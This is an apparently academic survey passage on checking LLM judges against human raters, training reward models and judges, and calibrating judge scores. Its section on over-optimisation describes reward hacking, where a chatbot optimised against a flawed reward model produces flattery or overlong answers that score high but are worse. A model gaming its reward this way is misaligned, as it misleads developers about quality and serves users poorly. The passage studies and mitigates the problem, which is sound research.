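Both tests allow a judge to agree with people more than people agree with one another. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, treat such judges as a separate category. They had three people and 54 language models score how well 1,994 answers matched reference answers. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.801. Comparing an answer with a reference is more objective than judging helpfulness, which helps explain the high agreement.

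Han and colleagues first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 models reached. They then placed each model in a group with the three people and calculated

z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ,

where κ_judge is the judge's average kappa with the people, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human kappas. They called a judge "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like, four were super-consistent and nine fell short. The nine included GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of only 0.728.

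Models in different categories can have nearly the same kappa. Bagel-34B was classed as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 was classed as human-like with a slightly higher kappa of 0.806. This can happen because Han and colleagues recalculate the human baseline for each group instead of using 0.801 throughout. The standard deviation is also estimated from the three pairs that three people form, which is very little data.

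Han and colleagues accept both kinds of judge and offer two explanations for super-consistency. Super-consistent judges may filter out individual people's mistakes, or they may ignore subtleties that lead people to disagree for good reasons. Agreement figures can't distinguish these explanations because, as in the earlier 70/30 example, a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with people more than they agree with one another, whether the minority made mistakes or had different preferences.

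### When models reproduce only the majority view

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and several language models grade the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar examination from 0 to 10. All the graders had the same question, official answer and grading rules. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

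On two of the three questions, the examiners and the models were equally consistent, both with an alpha of 0.75. On the third, the examiners' alpha was −0.34 and the models' was 0.68. Three candidates had reached the right conclusion on this question without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules don't specify how much to deduct for that omission. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and scored the answers 1, 1 and 2. The other two scored them between 6 and 8, and the three models between 5.5 and 7. All three models also identified the missing citation but treated it as less serious than the strict examiner did.

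Akarajaradwong and colleagues then had 23 more models grade the answers, for a total of 26. On the three disputed answers, 22 models gave average scores close to those of the two lenient examiners, and three gave averages between the lenient and strict scores. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 5.5, but it agreed poorly with that examiner on the other answers. Choosing a larger model or one from another company would not have reproduced the strict examiner's grading.

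A test based on agreement would favor replacing the strict examiner, the only person who held the minority view. Replacing that examiner with Claude raises the panel's alpha from 0.36 to 0.72, while replacing either of the others raises it to only 0.39 or 0.44.

With so few answers, the figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Without the three disputed answers, the examiners' alpha is 0.73 and the models' is 0.79. Three examiners are also too few to show how common the strict reading is in the profession, since it might be one person's habit or shared by half of all examiners.

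The alternative annotator test has the same tendency. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority label. In the example with Dana, a judge that agrees with her against the other two raters can at best tie, while a judge that agrees with the other two wins. When minority opinions matter, they suggest giving more weight to certain raters, or to items that a single rater flagged as harmful.

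Omar and colleagues recommend running AltRA-Test separately for each group of raters. They tried this on safety ratings of chatbot conversations from 123 people in 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the pooled ratings, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, and a judge is more likely to fail by chance when it is tested 13 times, so the results are a reason to collect more ratings from that group before concluding that the models misrepresent it.

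Without group labels, an evaluator can use a stricter version of the test that also rejects judges that raise agreement by more than the margin. This version needs far more data. Even with 300 items, simulated judges exactly as noisy as the human raters passed only 52% of the time.

### Shared errors and weak human agreement

None of these tests can detect an error that the judge shares with the raters. If Dana, Eve and Finn all overlook mistakes in longer answers, a judge that catches the mistakes will do worse than all three on these tests. To find such errors, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as an expert's check of the facts in a sample of answers. A judge can also pass these tests but get score levels or acceptance shares wrong, so those need separate checks.

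Passing means little if people hardly agree with one another. Omar and colleagues simulated a judge that chose labels at random. It passed in 62% to 92% of runs when the human alpha was below 0.05, because the human labels were then nearly random too, but it never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. They recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues want evaluators to report human agreement with every result, partly because someone could recruit careless raters to make a judge look good.

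Many preference datasets don't reach that level. The human alpha was 0.12 for choices between generated images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic voices. It was higher for MultiPref's comparisons of chatbot answers, at 0.28, and replacing one of the three ratings with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.33. For the images, videos and voices, evaluators would first have to find out why people disagree. If people simply have different tastes, a judge that predicts the share who prefer each output would be more useful than one that stands in for a single rater.

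## Training reward models and judges on the reference

If a judge fails these tests, evaluators can train it on the human reference data. Reward models learn from such data from the start. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the network to give higher numbers to the responses people chose.

### The reward-model loss

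Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to three answers means finding three scores. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates each score r from the text of the prompt and the answer. The formula for a single vote stays the same. If a person chose answer c over answer d, the model gives that choice the probability

σ(r_c − r_d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_d)).

As in the earlier fit, multiplying these probabilities over all the votes and taking logarithms gives the log-likelihood. Reversing its sign and averaging over N comparisons gives the usual loss, which training minimises:

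L = −(1/N) Σ ln σ(r_c − r_d).

A comparison adds 0.69 to the sum when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Each training step widens the gap in proportion to 1 − σ(r_c − r_d), which is 0.12 when the chosen answer is 2 points ahead and 0.88 when it is 2 points behind, so the model learns mostly from the pairs it ranks wrongly.

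For a pair with a single winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice, the other pairs and the limited length of training keep the scores finite.

This matters when people disagree. Suppose six out of ten people prefer answer B to answer A. With the majority label "B", the training target for the gap Δ between B and A is again infinite, just as it would be if all ten had agreed. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss for the pair is

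−0.6 ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(Δ)).

With a soft label of 0.6, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the reward difference Δ is σ(Δ) − 0.6, which is zero when Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A soft label of 0.9 would give a target difference of about 2.20.

Developers can enter the ten votes as ten separate comparisons, six for B and four for A, instead of calculating the shares, because the average loss is the same. Even one vote per pair can be enough if the dataset contains many similar pairs. For example, if the model can't tell 100 pairs apart and the votes on them split 60/40, the best gap for all of them is again 0.41. Information about the split is lost only when someone reduces several votes to a majority label before training.

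### Predicting a distribution over grades

A reward model trained this way still gives each answer one number with no fixed meaning. An ordinal reward model instead predicts how likely the answer is to deserve each grade on a scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one with grades from 1 to 9. This model needs no new output layer, because a language model already assigns a probability to every next word or symbol. The method takes the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 and rescales them to add up to 1.

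The model can learn these distributions from ordinary comparisons. It treats the grades of two answers as independent, so

P(A beats B) = Σ P(A gets grade k) × P(B gets a grade below k),

where the sum runs over all grades k. Take a shorter scale with three grades:

| Answer | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.5 |
| B | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.9 |

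A beats B if A gets a 2 and B gets a 1, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or if A gets a 3 and B gets a lower grade, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. In total, A has a 57% chance of winning and B has a 13% chance, and they tie in the remaining 30% of cases. If a person chose A, training raises A's chance of winning by moving A towards higher grades and B towards lower ones.

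The finished model uses the average grade as its score. Using the most likely grade instead lowered its benchmark results by 8.7% to 17.5%, mostly because it produced many ties.

Comparisons alone don't establish what each grade means, because the formula depends only on which grade is higher. A model that used only grades 1 to 5 could predict the same choices as one that used only 5 to 9. The researchers therefore labeled the training answers "bad", "normal" or "good" and tied these labels to grades 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The labels serve the same purpose as the two thresholds in Fang and colleagues' Gaussian reward model.

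A 32-billion-parameter language model trained with the ordinal loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher on every benchmark than the same model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. This is a fair test of the loss, but the gain is modest, and other choices can matter more. On PPE-P, the benchmark based on human votes, the best ordinal model reached 65.3%, while a smaller Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek, trained on different data, reached 68.3%.

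At all four model sizes, the quality labels slightly raised accuracy on PPE-P but lowered it on RewardBench. The paper suggests that the labels were too crude, since an AI system assigned most of them and people made only simple corrections. The labels did help with absolute scores. Experts picked 100 excellent and 100 poor answers, and the model with quality labels mostly graded the excellent ones 7 to 9 and the poor ones 1 to 3. Answers this different are easy to separate, so the test doesn't show whether grades of 5 or 6 are accurate.

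### Training a judge to predict vote shares

Li and colleagues trained judges to state the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer answer B. They tried two methods. In supervised training, the judge sees pairs that have several votes each and learns to write the share that chose B. In reinforcement learning, each pair has only one vote. The judge writes a probability p, and the training program pays it a reward based on the Brier score:

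reward = 1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. An answer without a readable number earns nothing.

It may seem odd that a judge can learn shares from votes that are all 0 or 1. But if a share s of people prefer B, the average reward for stating p is

s[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − s)[1 − p²]
= 1 − s(1 − s) − (p − s)².

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero only when p = s, so the judge gets the highest average reward by predicting the true share. If 70% prefer B, the average reward is 0.79 for predicting 0.7, 0.75 for predicting 0.5 and 0.70 for predicting 1. If the judge were instead rewarded only for guessing the vote correctly, it would get the highest average reward by always naming B.

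The proof shows which answer is best but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Li and colleagues also tried a reward based on the logarithm of the probability, which has essentially the same best answer. It gave worse results, possibly because its very large penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable.

Both methods had a budget of 50,000 votes. Supervised training used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. No person cast any of these votes. They all came from Gemini-2.5-Flash with its sampled personas. Li and colleagues then compared the judges' probabilities with the vote shares on 1,000 new pairs, again with ten Gemini votes each. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, were:

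| Method | Squared error | Calibration error | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1162 | 0.1285 | 80.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 80.7% |
| Supervised training on vote shares | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 87.1% |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest squared error. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a finished judge's confidence with a single number, had the lowest calibration error and beat supervised training on both measures. It can't change which answer the judge favours, though, so agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%. Reinforcement learning also raised how often the judge kept its verdict when the answers swapped places, from 80% to 89%. With a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning beat temperature scaling on both kinds of error.

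None of these judges is precise. Squared errors of 0.0764 and 0.0839 correspond to typical misses of about 28 and 29 percentage points. Most of this error comes from the judges, but some is noise in the reference, since even a perfect judge would have an expected squared error of up to 0.025 against a share based on ten votes.

Li and colleagues conclude that many pairs with one vote each are a better use of a training budget than fewer pairs with ten votes each. The two judges they compared differed in both the number of pairs and the training method, so the experiment supports the combination but can't show how much each contributed.

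Li and colleagues also ran a test on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Their F1 scores, which also penalise a judge for missing the rarer verdicts, were almost equal at 0.622 and 0.618. The test shows that training on simulated votes carried over to human majority labels, but not whether the judge can predict how people's votes split, because it used only the majority of the three votes.

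### Choosing which pairs to label

Some pairs are more useful for training than others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a vote gives about the gap between two answers' scores is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for a pair that splits people 50/50 and 0.09 for one that splits them 90/10. Many selection methods are therefore designed to pick pairs whose outcome is hard to predict.

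Selecting pairs can backfire when an automated judge supplies some of the labels. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that a judge's biases may cancel out in a random sample and reappear in a selected one. Suppose a developer wants to know how much people value citations, and the judge overstates the appeal of longer answers by ten percentage points. In a random sample, the longer answer has more citations in half the pairs and fewer in the other half, so the bias favours citations as often as it counts against them. But if the longer answer has more citations in 80% of the selected pairs and fewer in the other 20%, the judge overstates the appeal of citations by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average. Checking the judge on the random sample beforehand would not have revealed this error.

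Du and colleagues estimate the judge's bias and people's preferences together, and they select pairs for what they reveal about the preferences once the bias has taken its share. With one preference and one bias, the useful information is

A − C²/D,

where A is the information about the preference, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. If A and D are both 1, the 80/20 selection gives C = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and leaves 0.64, so 100 labels are worth only 64. If the longer answer always had more citations, nothing would be left, because no number of judge labels could separate the two. The method also gives priority to errors that would change what a chatbot trained on the reward model writes.

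On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, accounting for a judge's bias when choosing pairs reduced the average loss from acting on the wrong reward by 29.1%, compared with a method that corrected for the bias only afterwards. This loss is a proxy for what users would experience, but the method also predicted held-out human votes better. It depends on a good description of the judge's bias, and Du and colleagues show that a poorly learned description can eliminate the advantage.

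In their model, the algorithm chooses pairs for the judge, and a separate sample supplies trusted human votes. The same reasoning suggests that human votes are especially valuable on pairs where the bias favors the worse answer, such as a short answer with good sources against a long one without any.

### Correcting a reward model with Chatbot Arena scores

Developers can also use human votes on whole chatbots to correct an existing reward model. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the average scores that five reward models gave various chatbots with the chatbots' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. Chatbots with higher ratings generally got higher scores, but there were clear exceptions. The reward models greatly overrated Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model further trained on preference data, and sometimes placed it above much stronger chatbots.

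CHARM corrects this in four steps. It pairs the overrated chatbot with a reference chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, and converts their Elo ratings into an expected win rate:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_reference − Elo_overrated)/400)).

If the overrated chatbot's rating is 50 points lower, people should prefer its answers about 43% of the time. CHARM then calculates the win rate that the reward model implies by averaging σ(score gap) over 20,000 prompts, and finds the number that, added to all the overrated chatbot's scores, makes the two win rates match. If the implied win rate is 80% and the gap is the same on every prompt, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, the target gap is ln(0.43/0.57) = −0.28, and the correction is about −1.7. Real gaps vary, so the correction reverses the verdict only where the overrated chatbot had won by less than 1.7. Zhu and colleagues then retrain the reward model on the corrected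 verdicts.

They tested the results on RM-Bench, whose pairs differ subtly in quality but greatly in style. For Skywork, the reward model with the largest mismatch, accuracy on chat questions rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Retraining on the uncorrected verdicts gave 68.9%, so the gain came from the correction, not the extra training. But the average over all subjects rose only from 69.9% to 71.5%, and the reward model with the smallest mismatch got slightly worse. Using a separate correction for each type of prompt helped a little more.

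The correction also turned the training data against emojis. Skywork's original verdicts marked 357 answers with emojis as preferred and 150 as rejected. After the correction, 193 were preferred and 313 rejected. This isn't evidence that people dislike emojis, because CHARM lowers the score of everything the overrated chatbot writes. The retrained model therefore learns to mark down that chatbot's habits, whether or not voters disliked them.

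Zhu and colleagues assume that Arena ratings represent human preferences, but the ratings come only from people who choose to vote on that website, on prompts they wrote. If these voters are too easily impressed by confident or neatly formatted answers, a reward model corrected with their ratings will overrate those answers too. An Elo rating also averages over all Arena prompts, and CHARM applies it to prompts from other datasets, where the same people might have preferred the overrated chatbot more or less often. A developer whose target population is doctors or schoolchildren would need win rates from those groups.

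### What happens when a model optimises the reward

Evaluators usually test a reward model on ordinary answers, but developers use it to find or produce answers with unusually high scores. Some of those scores are high because the reward model is wrong.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are flattery with no useful content, and the reward model mistakenly gives them its highest scores. In a test on random pairs of answers, only about 2% of the pairs include flattery, so the mistake hardly affects accuracy. But if a developer generates 100 answers to each prompt and picks the one with the highest score, the developer will pick flattery for about 63% of prompts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The average score goes up while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

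Training a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers carries the same risk and adds another. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the chatbot's answers gradually stop resembling those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has correctly learned that raters prefer 300-word answers to 100-word ones may give even higher scores to 2,000-word answers, although raters saw none of that length.

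The best-known early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI in 2023. They plotted quality against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a chatbot's answers have moved from those of the original model. For picking the best of n answers, the conventional formula for the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.6 for n = 100. Quality at first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and then levelled off or fell, while the reward model's own scores kept rising. But a larger "gold" reward model replaced human raters, so the curves show how one model's scores differ from another's.

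Quality doesn't always rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still always picks the best answer, so picking from more answers does no harm. The effect of optimisation depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the kind of answer that optimisation searches for. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses as optimisation increases: quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A developer can't tell which of these to expect from a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

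More human data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in average quality, under the assumption that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s:

improvement ≤ s√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons make the second term 5.3, so moving the chatbot further than K = 5.3 can't raise the limit. The best possible improvement is then about 3.3 standard deviations. A million comparisons, 100 times as many, would raise it by 37%, to about 4.5.

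Aouad and colleagues checked the prediction with small reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak improvement grew almost exactly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, ln M itself fitted nearly as well, so the safest conclusion is that returns diminish very quickly. The pattern also held when a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, though the fit was slightly looser. All the labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the researchers leave a test with people to future work. They also used that model to find where quality peaked, so a developer without such a model needs human judgements to know when to stop.

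### Collecting new comparisons during training

If a reward model fails because the chatbot's answers have changed, an obvious remedy is to collect preferences on the new answers and retrain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this. In each round, the current chatbot answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a larger reward model labelled the pairs in place of human raters. The researchers then trained a new reward model, followed by a new chatbot.

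Over-optimisation shrank with each round but remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Starting each new chatbot from the original model was also safer than continuing from the last one, because bad behaviour learned early often persisted. The chatbot had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large models.

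Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of this benefit without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble what the chatbot now writes. This led to better chatbots in experiments on summaries and conversation. But the method can only reweight existing comparisons, so it can't do much about kinds of answers missing from the data.

### Held-out evaluators and fresh human comparisons

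A higher score from the reward model used to train a chatbot is poor evidence that the chatbot has improved. Developers therefore keep a second evaluator out of training and use it only for checks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) runs a check every 50 training steps, using pairs of answers from the current chatbot to measure how often the training reward model and a held-out one agree on which answer is better. Falling agreement is an early warning that the training reward model no longer judges the chatbot's answers reliably.

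A held-out evaluator works best when it measures something that the training reward ignores. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) give an example from image generation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. A reward that checks only whether the text in a picture is correct can rise while the rest of the picture gets worse, and an evaluator of overall image quality can detect this. The researchers warn that if the training reward measures overall image quality, the images can still drift away from realistic ones, and the drift is harder to notice.

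Evaluators can also share a bias. All five reward models in the CHARM study scored chatbots on the same prompts, and Zhu and colleagues saw signs of the same favouritism on a leaderboard that uses a language model as its judge. The overrated chatbots had all undergone preference training. A developer who had checked one of them with a second reward model could easily have concluded that it was excellent, and only the human votes on Chatbot Arena showed otherwise.

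Fresh human comparisons sometimes agree with the automated ones about which version of a model is better. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people and four language-model judges compared a chatbot's answers before and after training, without knowing which was which. The judges preferred the trained version in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. The majority of the human raters preferred it in 50.7%, preferred the original in 8.7%, and called the remaining 40.6% ties. The human raters were not experts, and the sample was small.

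In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged that the trained chatbot won 50% of comparisons and lost 22%, while human evaluators judged that it won 51% and lost 31%. The paper describes the two results as consistent. The win rates are close, but the chatbot's lead over its opponent was 28 points according to GPT-4.1 and 20 according to the human evaluators.

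Checks like these need a reasonable number of comparisons. With 100 votes and no ties, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and with 400 votes about five. Testing several versions from the same training run, rather than only the last, can show whether people stopped noticing improvements while the reward was still rising. The same comparisons are also well suited to training the next reward model, since they cover the answers the chatbot now gives. A developer who uses them for training first has to set some aside for testing, on prompts that neither the reward model nor the chatbot was trained on.

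## Adjusting a finished judge with a small human-rated sample

Training a judge usually takes thousands of labels and access to the model's weights, which developers don't have if they use another company's model. Post-hoc calibration avoids both requirements by leaving the judge as it is and correcting its scores with a formula fitted to a small set of human ratings.

Suppose people and the judge both score a random sample of 200 outputs. The evaluator uses 140 of them to fit a map from each judge score to an estimate of the human score, then tests the map on the other 60. All the answers to one prompt should go into the same group, since otherwise the test is too easy. If the map passes, the evaluator applies it to the thousands of outputs that only the judge has scored.

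Morandi (2026) points out in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* that this adjustment relies on the sample resembling the outputs the judge will score later, and on neither the judge nor the human raters changing in the meantime. A new version of the judge therefore needs a new calibration sample.

### Formulas for the map

The simplest map for ratings is a straight line, α + βj, where j is the judge's score. With α = 1.6 and β = 0.75, a judge score of 2 becomes 3.1 and a 4 becomes 4.6.

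Some judges instead report a probability p that people prefer answer B. Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing the logarithm of the odds by a number T:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1/T) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

If T is 2, a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9, becomes odds of 3 and a probability of 0.75. Platt scaling adds a constant b, which can correct a lean towards one of the options:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b.

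With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.65. A probability of 0.55 becomes 0.40, so the corrected judge now favours answer A, which temperature scaling could never cause. The evaluator chooses T, or a and b, to make the human votes in the calibration sample as likely as possible. Platt scaling also works for ratings, with the formula

h_min + (h_max − h_min) × σ(Aj + B),

where h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human scores. This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted to their anchors.

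Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. Among all maps g that never decrease, it picks the one that minimises

Σ (h_i − g(j_i))²,

where h_i and j_i are the human and judge scores for output i. In practice, it starts with the average human rating at each judge score and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose ten outputs with a judge score of 2 have an average human rating of 3.4, and twenty with a judge score of 3 have an average of 3.1. The method pools all thirty, so both judge scores become 3.2.

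Quantile matching compares the two distributions of scores. If F_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j, and F_H is the same for human scores, the map is

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)).

Suppose 40% of the judge's scores are at or below 3. If the cumulative share of human ratings reaches 40% at a score of 4, a 3 from the judge becomes a 4.

| Score | Judge scores at or below it | Human ratings at or below it | Corrected judge score |
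|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| 3 | 40% | 15% | 4 |
| 4 | 75% | 40% | 5 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

After the correction, 60% of outputs score 5, 25% score 4, 10% score 3 and 5% score 2, the same distribution as in the human ratings.

Quantile matching ignores which human rating belongs to which output, so shuffling the human ratings would produce the same map. If the judge's scores in the example were unrelated to the human ratings, the corrected scores would still have the right distribution, but they would differ from the human ratings by 0.83 points on average. Giving every output the human average of 4.4 would reduce that error to 0.72. Isotonic regression would do roughly that, because it is fitted to pairs of judge scores and human ratings, and these pairs would show no relationship.

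For any correction, Morandi therefore recommends reporting the error in the average, the typical error for a single output, and the mismatch between the two distributions.

### Why calibration can't repair a ranking

Calibrating a judge's scores with a strictly increasing map doesn't change their order, so pair accuracy, rank correlations and the choice of the best of several answers stay the same. A judge that ranks flattery above a useful answer will still do so after calibration, although both scores will be more realistic.

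Isotonic regression and quantile matching can also give two different scores the same corrected value, as happened to 4 and 5 in the table, but they can't reverse the order of two scores. Fitting separate maps for legal and medical answers can change how legal answers rank against medical ones, but it can't reverse the order within either topic.

Morandi suggests that if the slope β is probably below 0.3, the judge's scores barely track human ratings, and the evaluator should fix the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores. But the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the human ratings' standard deviation to that of the judge's scores. A judge with a respectable correlation of 0.6 has a slope of only 0.25 if its scores have 2.4 times the standard deviation of the human ratings, so evaluators should also check the correlation.

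### A comparison of 17 methods

In the broadest test so far, *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) applied 17 correction methods to four language-model judges on five datasets, all with ratings from 1 to 5. They kept 30% of the data for testing. Fourteen methods made the scores significantly more accurate.

Quantile matching ranked first overall. It reduced the median error by 31%, from about 0.77 points to 0.53, and the earth mover's distance between the judge's score distribution and the human one by 28%. Quantile matching is designed to minimise this distance, so the second result is less impressive than it looks. A simpler method had a slightly lower median error, at 0.52. It averages the human ratings of the few sample outputs whose judge scores are closest to the new output's.

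The median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Calibration moved the judges' scores much closer to people's, but the judges were no better at telling which of two answers people would rate higher. In Lyu and Thompson's audit of workers' ratings, correcting the scores likewise fixed their average level but did not improve the judges' weak ordering.

Few labels were needed. With 100 labels, the error was typically about 2% higher than with the whole calibration pool, and with 200 it was about the same. For methods fitted in one go, ten times as much data reduced the error by only 4.3%. This makes sense for a five-point scale, where the map is just five numbers.

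Quantile matching's lead over the other methods is less certain. Subasic and colleagues updated some methods after every label and seem to have reported each run at its best point on the test data, which would understate those methods' error. The averages show a narrower lead, with an error of 0.61 for quantile matching and 0.63 for the best method fitted once on all the data.

The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method. On BiGGen Bench, which has a separate scoring guide for every task, no method brought the error close to the average for the five datasets. A judge may be too strict under one guide and too lenient under another, and a single map can correct only the average of the two. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each task or quality, but that is impractical when every prompt has its own guide. As a compromise for guides with few ratings,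 Morandi proposes starting a new guide's estimates at the average intercept and slope of the others and adjusting them as ratings come in, so that even five ratings are of some use.

Calibration also narrowed the gap between small and large judges. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B started with clearly larger errors than GPT-5, but calibration shrank the differences by 84% and 70%, to 0.02 and 0.07 points. A developer who needs accurate score levels could therefore save money by calibrating a smaller judge. But since calibration doesn't improve how a judge ranks answers, a small judge with the same error as GPT-5 may still be worse at picking the better answer. The smallest models benefited less, and for one of them, Qwen3.5-2b, the gap to GPT-5 more than doubled, perhaps because up to 20% of its outputs were unreadable.

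More flexible maps need more labels. Morandi compared a straight line with a small neural network that can learn almost any smooth curve. Both removed nearly all of an average error of 0.71 points, with 100 labels as well as with 1,500. With 100 labels, the line matched the distribution better, and the two had about the same error on single outputs. With 1,500, that error was 0.320 points for the network and 0.359 for the line, which had stopped improving long before because it could not follow the curve in the judge's bias. Morandi built that curve into an artificial judge and used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones. The experiment illustrates the trade-off, but the number of labels at which a flexible map becomes worthwhile will differ for real judges.

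### Conflicting results for isotonic regression

Isotonic regression worked well in a hospital study and looked unreliable in a study of judge panels. In the hospital study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had three language models score diagnoses of patients in South Africa on a scale of 1 to 5. The models were about one point stricter than panels of medical specialists. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each model and each quality they scored, removed this difference.

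*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), by contrast, lists isotonic regression among the methods not to use in practice. Li combined the verdicts of 38 to 174 judges into one probability per pair of answers, then corrected that probability. According to Li, isotonic regression memorised the calibration data.

| Study | Labels per map | Scores to correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassett and colleagues | Up to 330 | One model's ratings from 1 to 5 | Average difference removed, but scores closer together |
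| Subasic and colleagues | Roughly 600 to 1,700 | One model's ratings from 1 to 5 | Error 26% lower, but distribution 9% further from people's |
| Li | Roughly 175 to 1,500 | Probabilities from a panel | Overfitting, according to Li |

Much of the difference depends on how many labels support each step of the map. With 330 labels and five possible scores, each step has 66 labels on average, so a few odd ratings have little effect. A panel's probability can take many values, and some may occur only two or three times in the sample. Suppose three pairs have a panel probability of 0.8 and people chose B in all three. Isotonic regression sets the corrected probability to 1 unless the labels at neighbouring scores lower it. But if people prefer B in 80% of such pairs, they will choose B in all three about half the time. Platt scaling is safer here because it fits only two numbers to the whole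 sample.

Li gives a slightly different explanation, that the panel's probabilities were concentrated on a few values. Having few distinct scores is harmless when each has plenty of labels, as the hospital study shows, but it becomes a problem when most outputs share a few scores and the rest are spread thinly over the others. The harm also depends on how error is measured. Under the logarithmic loss that Li used, a map that predicts 100% and is wrong gets an enormous penalty, while a wrong step on a five-point scale produces an error of a point or two at most.

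Li's experiment is weak evidence of overfitting, however. The reported loss for isotonic regression is 0.001, the lowest value possible after Li limited all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. Li attributes this figure to memorisation but doesn't show that isotonic regression does badly on new pairs. Another method, beta calibration, raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100% on one benchmark. It's hard to see how, since the method uses only the share of judges who voted for each answer. Perhaps nearly all the pairs had the same label, for instance because the data always coded the correct answer as 1, in which case the method could reach 100% by ignoring the votes. The labels were also benchmark answers, not human preferences.

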